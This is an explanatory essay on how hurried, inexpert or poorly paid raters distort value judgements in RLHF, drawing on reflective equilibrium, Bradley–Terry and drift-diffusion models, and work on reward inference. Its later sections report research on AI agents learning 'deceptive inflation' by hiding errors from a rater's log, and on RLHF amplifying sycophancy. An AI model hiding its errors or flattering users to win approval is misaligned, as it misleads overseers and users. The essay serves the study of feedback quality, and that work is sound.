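# How time pressure, low expertise and poor incentives distort human value judgements, and what this does to human feedback

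## What it means for a value judgement to be inaccurate

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgements. People called raters, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up button, mark the answers they think are better, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Some of their judgements are about facts, such as whether a date is right or a program runs. Others are value judgements, which are verdicts on what is better, acceptable or worth choosing. Raters often make value judgements quickly, on subjects they know little about, for pay that rewards speed, and their verdicts can differ from what they would stand by after thinking it over.

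Suppose a rater who knows nothing about dementia has three minutes to compare two answers to a woman whose father has early dementia and wants to keep driving. The first answer is warm and well laid out, and tells the daughter to take the car keys today. The second is plainer, and suggests a driving assessment and a talk with the father before anyone decides. The rater picks the first. Given an hour, she would have read that some people in the early stages still drive safely and that a specialist can test for it. She would also have thought about how she would want her own children to treat her, and picked the second. Her three-minute choice looks like a mistake, but it is hard to say what she got wrong, because there is no answer key for how much say a man with dementia should have over whether he drives.

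### From one rater's choice to a trained model

The rater has made a preference comparison, a choice of the better of two AI answers. Developers collect many of these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a chatbot to what people like. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether such data reflect real preferences, describes three stages. First, raters compare pairs of answers. Second, developers train a separate system, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives any answer a score, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. Third, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

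In that last stage, the reward model scores answers that no person has read, using the patterns it learned from the raters' comparisons. If hurried raters tend to favour a warm tone and firm instructions, the reward model will give higher scores to answers with those features, on dementia and on any other subject where the pattern fits.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the method assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think this is a fair approximation when everyone understands the criterion in the same way, already holds a stable view, and answers through an interface that does not distort it. Many comparisons meet these conditions because one answer is clearly worse. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which has no consistent direction, so averaging many independent judgements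 reduces it. Systematic error pushes judgements in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If hurried raters are all swayed by a warm tone, asking a thousand of them instead of ten makes the wrong result look more certain. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons to expect systematic errors.

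Preference comparisons are one of several ways human judgement enters AI training. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find it at every stage of the training process, from curating data to auditing systems and overseeing them in use. AI models now do some of the rating, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that developers still use people to train and evaluate those AI raters. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the limits of human cognition under time pressure contribute to errors that training then builds into the AI system.

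### Humans as the source of human values

It sounds odd to call people inaccurate about their own values, because humans seem best placed to know what humans value. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind relied on this idea when they argued that people must stay involved in overseeing AI. An AI rater had beaten the human raters in their fact-checking experiments, but they wrote that on human preferences, humans are "definitionally more accurate" than anything non-human.

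When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner objected in a comment. He argued that a person's answer to a question does not give direct access to some underlying truth. He said that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them, which would be a paradox if humans were always accurate about their values.

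Sophie Bridgers, replying for the team, distinguished definitional accuracy from empirical accuracy. Definitional accuracy is the claim that humans are by definition the source of what counts as a human value, so an AI's action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. Empirical accuracy concerns what people report under actual conditions, and she agreed that people can then be wrong about their underlying values and about what those values imply for a decision. The conditions she named are time pressure, the expertise and background of the people asked, the incentives the task gives them, and the "dependent measure", meaning what the task records (a choice, a rating, a click). All four apply to the dementia case, where the rater has three minutes and no knowledge of the subject. If she earns a fixed sum per comparison, reading up costs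 her money. The form asks which answer is more helpful, though the developer may want to know which would do the family more good.

Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for the definitional claim. Their restated claim was that humans are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get from them. Steiner accepted this, but the two sides still disagreed about what to do when people are inaccurate.

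The definitional claim, restated like that, is hard to deny, but it settles little beyond ruling out actions that nobody would endorse. It can't be used to determine whether a particular rater got a particular comparison right. It also relies on the phrase "under the best case empirical conditions", so the definition already assumes that some conditions for judging are better than others. Empirical accuracy makes that assumption explicit. Measuring it requires comparing the judgements people give under actual conditions with what they would endorse on reflection, and specifying what reflection involves.

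### What the rater could be wrong about

Part of her mistake was the factual assumption that a diagnosis of dementia makes a man unfit to drive. Correcting that belief may reverse her verdict without changing her values. Errors of this sort are common in value judgements because, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) observes, values are entangled with many facts about the world, and nobody building a model can cleanly separate the two.

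She could also know all the facts and still choose badly by her own standards. Perhaps she decided based on tone, although she would say, if asked, that tone matters little compared with a man's independence. She would then be misjudging what her values imply in this case.

A rater may also have answered a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a rater who values emotional support picks the warm answer, she has reported her preference accurately. The error arises when the developer takes her choice as a judgement of something else, such as how informative the answer is.

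One person can also want several things at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which can conflict. A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up has correctly reported a short-term want. The rating is an error only if it was meant to measure one of the others, and somebody has to choose which one. RLHF as usually practised leaves that choice implicit in the rating form.

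### The reflective standard

The natural candidate for a target is what a person would accept after more time, information and thought. In an early statement of this idea within AI safety, Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Philosophers have worked for much longer on what the correction would involve.

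The best-known account comes from John Rawls, who began *A Theory of Justice* (1971) from what he called considered judgements, those in which a person's moral capacities are most likely to show without distortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises his conditions. The person should be capable of reaching the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. She should be in circumstances that let her reach it, and so not scared or upset. She should also be motivated to reach it, with nothing to gain or lose from the result. These conditions correspond closely to expertise, time and incentives on Bridgers's list. Rawls has no counterpart to the dependent measure, presumably because he was considering a philosopher's own reflection and not answers on someone else's form.

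Considered judgements are the starting point for the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person looks for principles that would explain her judgements, tests them against further cases and arguments, and revises the principles or the judgements until they agree. The rater might try the principle that nobody should lose a freedom because of a diagnosis alone. She would then ask whether she accepts it for an airline pilot with epilepsy. If she doesn't, she has to change either the principle or her verdict on the father. A judgement has her reflective endorsement if she would continue to accept it after such a process.

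On informed-preference accounts, a person's real preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a demanding version in which her real preferences are the desires that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. These accounts handle the rater's false belief about dementia and driving well, but it is less clear how they apply to a rater who has the facts and gives too much weight to tone.

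Neither account guarantees that the person ends up with good values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge rightly and still make a grossly mistaken decision with full confidence. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium oppose screening out such judgements in advance, because they think reflection itself should determine which judgements are unjustified. Accuracy in this sense means that a person's judgements match those she would make under better conditions, so a consistent bigot's judgements can be perfectly accurate.

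Philosophers also disagree about whether to discard hesitant judgements, as Rawls proposed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replied that low confidence is no reason to discard a judgement before reflection starts. A later critic added that doing so can increase the distortion, since a person's doubts may be the best part of her outlook. RLHF developers face a similar question when they drop or down-weight comparisons on which raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this practice removes complex cases along with careless answers.

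### When there is nothing settled to report

So far the rater has had a view that was hard to elicit, but sometimes the rater has no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question on two occasions barely correlated. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on those issues. An answer from someone with no view on the question is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues found a clear example in a public dataset of ratings, where one rater scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It makes little sense to ask which score was accurate.

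A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so it depends on how the question is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the standard version of this idea in 1995, drawing on experiments in which people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher. The same rating dataset contains a likely case. A rater scored an AI's neutral answer on whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and, another time, at 54. Neutrality can look balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater focused on a different reading each time. Unlike the scores for "Hello", these carry some information, because both readings involve something the rater cares about. If she preferred one answer to another in three contexts out of four, it would be fair to call that a weak preference and train on it.

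Kanwal and Tran draw the stronger conclusion that eliciting a preference influences how that preference forms. On their view, a longer and calmer interview helps to create a different preference rather than uncovering what the rater thought all along, and we need a reason to rank the new preference above the first.

In his second reply to Bridgers and colleagues, Steiner also questioned whether there can be a single scale of accuracy, since people's conclusions depend on semi-arbitrary things such as what they happened to read or how somebody framed the arguments. The rater may confirm her choice after an hour with road-accident statistics but reverse it after an hour with memoirs by people with dementia. Rawls allowed that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. Training doesn't obviously help either. The Stanford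 Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers showed order and framing effects that neither reflection nor expertise reduced.

This objection is serious, but it applies to fewer cases than it might seem. If the rater would drop her three-minute choice after an hour of reading any reasonable set of materials, the choice was inaccurate. If her verdict would depend on which materials she read, "inaccurate" has no settled meaning, and researchers who give her only the accident statistics will learn mostly about the effect of their own selection. How many real comparisons are of each kind is an empirical question.

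Steiner also asked what follows if snap judgements and heuristics are an important part of being human. The reflective standard can partly accommodate them, since a person may decide on reflection to trust her first reaction to a cruel joke. But the reflective judgement is still final, and someone who thinks it shouldn't be has no reason to accept the standard.

### The yardsticks studies use

Nobody can observe what a rater would endorse after ideal reflection, so researchers observe something nearby.

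The closest thing to a test of a value judgement's accuracy is to show people their own choice again, with more time or information, or beside a principle they say they accept, and ask whether they want to change it. This lets people judge their own values more directly than any other test does. But Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less, especially when their first preference was weak. Some will therefore defend a choice they would not have made if they were starting fresh, and the method will miss those errors. It can also count sound choices as errors, if people take the request to reconsider as a hint that something was wrong.

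Asking the same question again later, without comment, is less leading. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session's 60 choices included the same six, shown twice with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Those who took longer over the repeated choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent, probably because people take longer over choices they find hard.

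An inconsistency of that size limits what we can learn from any single answer, but it does not show which answer to trust. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could happen because they were tired or because they were gradually working out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that noise cannot be distinguished from a legitimate change of mind by looking at choices alone, and they leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. Repeating questions also fails to detect consistent errors, so a rater who is swayed by a warm tone every time will look perfectly reliable.

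Rewording a question or reordering its options can catch some problems that repeating it misses. If two wordings ask the same thing, a rater who answers them differently is responding to something she herself would call irrelevant. Ghafouri and colleagues treat different answers to the same item at different times as a sign of a non-attitude, and different answers to equivalent wordings as a sign of a constructed preference. They treat sensitivity to order as a sign that the rater is settling for the first acceptable option. None of these tests detects a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because her answers will be consistent. Researchers also have to decide which wordings are equivalent, which can be controversial on a moral question.

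Other researchers ask people to judge advice once they know how things turned out. Hindsight gives people information that nobody would have had at an earlier rating, and it is a good check on answers that please at first and disappoint later. But these later judgements also depend on luck. If the father passes his assessment and has an accident the following week, the daughter may condemn the second answer, although it was the better advice given what anyone could have known. Living with the decision may also have changed her preferences.

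The last common standard is the verdict of experts who work without a time limit. Studies that use it as the reference answer treat it as correct when they score raters. It removes two of Bridgers's conditions, hurry and ignorance, and it works well for factual questions. A specialist in dementia can say how likely the father is to drive safely. The specialist also has a better-informed opinion than the rater about how much risk to other people his independence is worth, but it is still the specialist's opinion. Scoring the rater against it measures whether she agrees with experts, who may or may not hold the view she would reach through her own reflection.

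### Why answer keys favour facts

Studies with a reference answer give the clearest results, and nearly all of them test facts, for practical reasons. Jain and colleagues had raters check AI answers sentence by sentence, instead of judging whole answers, because this made reliable labels easier to collect. They name moral reasoning as an area where there might be no good way to get such labels.

Shi and colleagues apply the same filter on a larger scale. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets for testing how well people oversee AI, and included a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate and experts or curated answer keys supported them. The items include 120 questions on bias and fairness, which the team built from legislation and medical sources so that a rater can in principle look up the answer. Only one dataset, with 800 items, is classed as alignment and values.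 Each of its items shows two AI responses from a conversation, and the correct answer is the one the original participant preferred. A high score on this dataset means that a rater predicts a stranger's preference well, but even this interpretation calls for caution because the raters did not see some earlier parts of the conversation that the participant had seen.

Researchers have not worked out how to score value judgements when reasonable people could disagree about the verdict. Some of the Google DeepMind group have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose staff led the study by Shi and colleagues. A commenter on their announcement, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, asked how they would score such judgements on matters like emotional dependence on AI companions.

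Error rates from factual tasks still bear on value judgements, because many of them rest on facts. A rater who mistakenly believes that a diagnosis of dementia ends a person's driving will misjudge the two answers for that reason alone. No answer key covers how she weighs a warm tone against a man's independence, so researchers have to check that by asking her again in some form.

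## How judgement errors enter a learned reward

A reward model is trained on raters' choices, not their reasons. The training software infers a score for each answer from these choices, which requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Some judgement errors fit the usual assumption and do little harm, while others violate it and end up in the scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

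P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and the share preferring answer A approaches 100% as its lead grows. The parameter β measures how consistently raters pick the higher-scoring answer. At a β of 0, they choose at random. When A leads by one point, raters pick it 55% of the time if β is 0.2, 73% if β is 1, and 95% if β is 3.

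The software looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Choices determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They also cannot separate β from the size of those differences, because a β of 2 with a one-point difference predicts the same choices as a β of 1 with a two-point difference. Developers typically use one β value for all raters and comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this treats every departure from the scores as uniform random noise.

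When the noise is of that kind, comparisons work very well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that if raters follow the formula and see everything relevant, enough comparisons determine the scores up to an added constant. If raters are less consistent, developers only have to buy more comparisons.

Real raters can be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. Ignoring ties, a rater with an independent 80% chance of picking her favoured answer each time would agree with herself equally often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was lower where people had called one answer only slightly better, as the formula predicts for small leads.

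### Haste that only adds noise

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for time. Psychologists have a model of choice that does, the drift-diffusion model. In this model a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and stops when she has enough for one of them. Her running total starts at zero and moves towards the option she values more at an average rate v, while noise of size s pushes it up and down. She chooses that option if the total reaches an upper bound a, and the other one if it reaches −a. The rate v depends on how much more she values one option, and the bound a on how cautious she is. The model gives

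P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

"Correct" means only that she picks the option she values more, and the time excludes her reading time. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

Suppose v = 0.5 and s = 1. With a bound of 2, she takes 3.0 units of time on average and is correct 88% of the time. If she hurries and halves the bound to 1, she is more than three times as fast, taking 0.9 units on average, and is still correct 73% of the time.

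This first formula is the Bradley–Terry model in another notation, as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. If v is the difference between the two scores, then β equals 2a/s². Halving the bound a therefore halves β, here from 4 to 2, without changing the scores, so the hurried rater has the same preferences as the patient one but reports them less reliably.

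Developers can make up for this haste by hiring more raters. Three hurried raters together take about as long as one patient rater, and their majority is correct 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the patient rater. With seven hurried raters, the majority is correct 91% of the time. Fast, cheap rating would therefore be sensible if time pressure had no other effect on people.

### Haste that changes what raters look at

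Time pressure may also change what a rater pays attention to. A rater can see tone and layout at a glance, but has to read and think to judge whether advice is sound. In the drift-diffusion model, this shift in attention changes v itself and can reverse its sign.

Suppose raters judge the two answers about the father with dementia on substance and polish. Careful raters give substance a weight of 1.0 and polish a weight of 0.2, while hurried raters give substance 0.3 and polish 0.8. The answer recommending a driving assessment is one unit better in substance and one unit worse in polish. Careful raters score it 0.8 points higher than the other answer (1.0 − 0.2), and with β = 1 the formula predicts that 69% of them will prefer it. Hurried raters score it 0.5 points lower (0.3 − 0.8), and the predicted share falls to 38%.

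If 101 people vote, each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the voters are the hurried raters, whose errors tend to be in the same direction, the majority picks the assessment answer less than 1% of the time.

When the two groups are mixed, the average vote goes against the assessment answer once hurried raters make up more than about 61% of the pool. The weights are invented, so these figures don't estimate how bad real rating is. They show that a moderate shift in attention can reverse a large group's verdict, even when more than a third of individual raters still choose well.

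### Why choices alone do not reveal the bias

A developer who had only the hurried raters' choices would see nothing wrong, because people who care more about polish would produce the same data. The hurried raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with scores that weight substance at 0.3 and polish at 0.8. The reward model would therefore fit them perfectly and predict new choices by the same raters as well as possible.

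Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

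A rater who keeps choosing the polished answer might want polish and choose well. She might want substance but misjudge it when rushed. She might also want nothing in particular and pick by habit, or detest polish and reliably choose what she likes least. The last two explanations are implausible, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward together with the planner, the process that turns the reward into choices. Implausible explanations were among the simplest, because a program can construct them from the behaviour with very little extra code. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so a sensible reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

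They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is more complicated than the silly ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods. A full account of the participants' behaviour would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

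On their view, an observer needs a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree. One example is the assumption that a person's choice after an hour is closer to what she wants than her choice after three minutes. This is also the reflective standard, so a developer who corrects for haste has taken a side in the philosophical dispute over that standard.

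The theorem still allows inference, because a few good assumptions can let data determine the rest. But it implies that collecting more data will not solve the problem by itself. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that much of the work on learning from imperfect people assumes that their mistakes are temporary and that more data will correct them.

### How much a wrong model of the rater costs

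Developers cannot learn the model of the rater from behaviour, so they have to assume one, and it will be wrong to some degree. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much this error matters. They studied software that infers a reward from watching people act, which is closely related to learning from comparisons.

They first show that when the possible actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model of the person can be almost perfect in every situation and still lead to an inferred reward very far from the true one. However, the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

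The second result excludes such people by assuming, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never turns someone who prefers chocolate into someone who prefers vanilla. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation problems violate the assumption. But in their simulations of short-sighted people and people who overrate their control over events, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers changed their model from an ideal player towards these real ones, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily.

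The bound is only moderately reassuring for rating, because it guarantees a small reward error only when the modelling error is small. In the worked example, a developer who assumes the raters are careful expects 69% of them to choose the assessment answer, but 38% do. The modelling error is therefore large, and the bound allows a large reward error.

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that wrongly treating a person's irrationality as ordinary noise damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward and missed a better one further off. Software built on the assumption that she could see everything inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. When the software accounted for her short sight, her behaviour was informative, and some kinds of irrationality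 even made inference easier. So developers could, in principle, learn a great deal from hurried raters if they knew how hurry affects raters' judgements.

### When raters see only part of what the AI did

Raters who weigh answers sensibly, unlike the hurried rater, can still go wrong because they see too little of what the AI did. Lang and colleagues analysed this case mathematically. Their rater forms a belief about what the AI did from what she can observe, then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it rewards behaviour for how good it looks to her.

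In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads a log of its work. For one installation, the agent can let any error appear in the log or add a command that hides errors. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the empty log to one with an error message. Her preference is reasonable given her belief, but it trains the agent to hide errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent does better in training by making raters overestimate its performance.

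Too much suspicion also does harm. Another installer prints nothing when it succeeds, unless the agent asks for a long report that the rater would rather not read. If she suspects that silence means the agent skipped the step, the agent learns to print the report every time. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up something of real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues proved that when training settles on behaviour that looks best but is not best, the behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their proof applies to cases where events fully determine what the rater sees.

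Modelling the rater correctly only partly solves the problem. In four small simulations, standard training failed every time. When the researchers gave the software the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The remaining obstacle is missing information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched on the command that hides errors, so comparing logs cannot show how much the rater would mind the command. A reward that strongly favours the command fits her choices as well as her true reward does.

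Time pressure can also limit what a rater sees, even when nothing is hidden from her. A rater with three minutes for a long answer reads only part of it and has to guess at the rest. More time would help her, but it would not help a rater whose log leaves out the errors.

Raters may also be mistaken about the AI. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives flawlessly but disastrous if it drives clumsily, so the right preference depends on how well the car will drive after training. In an experiment, the researchers changed human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the agent's abilities. A rater may therefore prefer the cliff road because they misjudge the car's skill, not because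 they like risk.

### Why optimisation enlarges the error

In the worked example, hurried raters preferred the polished answer by 62% to 38%. A chatbot trained on their choices may give polished answers more than 62% of the time, because training pushes it towards whatever scores highest.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose the original chatbot gives the polished answer and the assessment answer equally often, and the polished one scores 0.5 points higher. At k = 1, the trained chatbot gives the polished answer 62% of the time, which is how often raters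 prefer it. At k = 4 it does so 88% of the time, and at k = 10 more than 99%.

Optimisation also exploits errors in how the reward weighs one quality against another. Under the hurried raters' weights, an answer that loses two units of substance and gains one unit of polish scores 0.2 points higher. Careful raters would score it 1.8 points lower. Training will keep favouring such changes for as long as the chatbot can find ways to make them and the penalty allows it.

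Optimisation does not always increase the error. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, and showed that weak optimisation increases it when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and reduces it when correcting answers score higher. Any increase is very small if the original chatbot almost never agrees with the false belief. Sycophancy may not increase even when raters favour agreement in most pairs of answers, because a few pairs in which they overwhelmingly reject it can outweigh many mild preferences for it.

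They tested these conditions on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. This supports the mechanism, but picking the best of several answers is simpler than training, and experiments that train models on flawed judgements are needed to show what happens in training.

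Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour agreement because supportive answers feel better, and because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark the correction as wrong. The second error is a direct effect of low expertise. They conjecture that it is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as when ordinary users click a thumbs-up button.

### Can a better noise model absorb the problem?

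Many researchers would reply that these problems count only against the crude assumption of a single β for everyone, and that a better model of raters' errors would fix them. A common first step is to give each rater her own β, so that careless raters count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of question and unreliable on others. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, went further and adjusted the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy.

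Horter and colleagues let β vary with every comparison. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and β falls smoothly from near 1 towards 0 as D rises. Because D depends on the answer chosen, a rater who resists a tempting mistake keeps full weight. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger about thirty biases, using simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the chatbot answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Training with any fixed β cut that to about 1.8%, while training with the varying β raised it to 67.6%.

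Every fixed β fails because, for any positive β, the formula predicts that more than half of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. In the worked example, the assessment answer leads by 0.8 points on the careful weights, but only 38% of hurried raters choose it. The software can match that figure only by changing the scores, so it learns the hurried raters' scores. A smaller β changes only the scale of those scores.

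The adjusted β works by removing biased choices, so that the sound minority determines the learned reward. It therefore requires some sound choices and an AI judge that can distinguish them from biased ones. For the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge had the direction backwards.

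All of these questions have an answer key. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI system overrules people's stated preferences, and they defend doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. No such experiment shows how much warmth should count in advice to a worried daughter, so a judge that marked down warm answers would be applying somebody's view of what she ought to want.

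Ghafouri and colleagues add that Bradley–Terry-type models do not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that vary with wording and order. They also found that real raters' inconsistencies are skewed in a particular direction. A richer model can represent these differences, but the developer has to specify which variation is error, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to that choice.

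### What response times can add

Developers could also record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, two raters can both pick the better answer 73% of the time for different reasons. One has a moderate preference and little caution (v = 0.5, a = 1), and takes 0.9 units of time on average. The other has a preference half as strong and twice the caution (v = 0.25, a = 2), and takes 3.7 units. Developers could tell from the times, but not from the choices, that the first rater is hasty and the second is torn.

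If a developer codes each choice as +1 or −1 and sets the noise s to 1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a. Choices alone give only the product 2va. With both quantities, the developer can solve separately for strength of preference (v) and caution (a).

Response times help most when preferences are strong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of a shopper who skips nearly every product an online shop suggests. Her choices are almost all the same, but she skips some products at once and hesitates over others. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear reward, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of preference. With response times added, the error grows much more slowly.

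Response times can also help when raters differ. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to use them to recover the average preference of a mixed group without knowing who gave which answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only choices cannot always adapt to new kinds of rater, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Both results assume that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

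Comparing long texts may not fit that description, because reading takes time whatever the rater prefers, and the time depends on the text. To avoid strong assumptions, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater, and treated faster choices as stronger preferences. In simulations, their method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, obscured the link between time and preference. Agreement between raters was a better measure of preference strength and improved the reward model's score on a separate test by three percentage points.

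Even perfect timing data would not expose the hurried raters in the worked example. Their evidence builds towards the polished answer at a rate of 0.5, and the method would estimate that rate accurately. Using timing data might even increase the error, because the method would treat a quick choice based on layout as a strong preference.

Developers can learn more by varying how long raters have than by recording how long they take. In the drift-diffusion model, reduced caution is a lower bound, which moves choices towards an even split but never past it, because the drift rate v keeps its sign. If a developer randomly assigns raters to short and long deadlines, and the majority prefers one answer under the short deadline and the other under the long one, then reduced caution cannot be the whole explanation, and what the raters were weighing must also have changed. The experiment would still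 not show which majority to train on. The developer would need a reason to trust the slower choice, such as finding that raters who see both of their choices stand by the slower one.

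## Do people stand by their choices when they reconsider them?

Economists have run most of the experiments that let people reconsider their earlier choices, using lotteries instead of AI answers. How much risk a person should take has no correct answer, but her choices should still follow some simple rules of consistency. If she breaks a rule she accepts, she has made a mistake by her own standards, whatever her taste for risk.

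The method goes back to a 1952 dispute between the economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage. In the standard version of Allais's example, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

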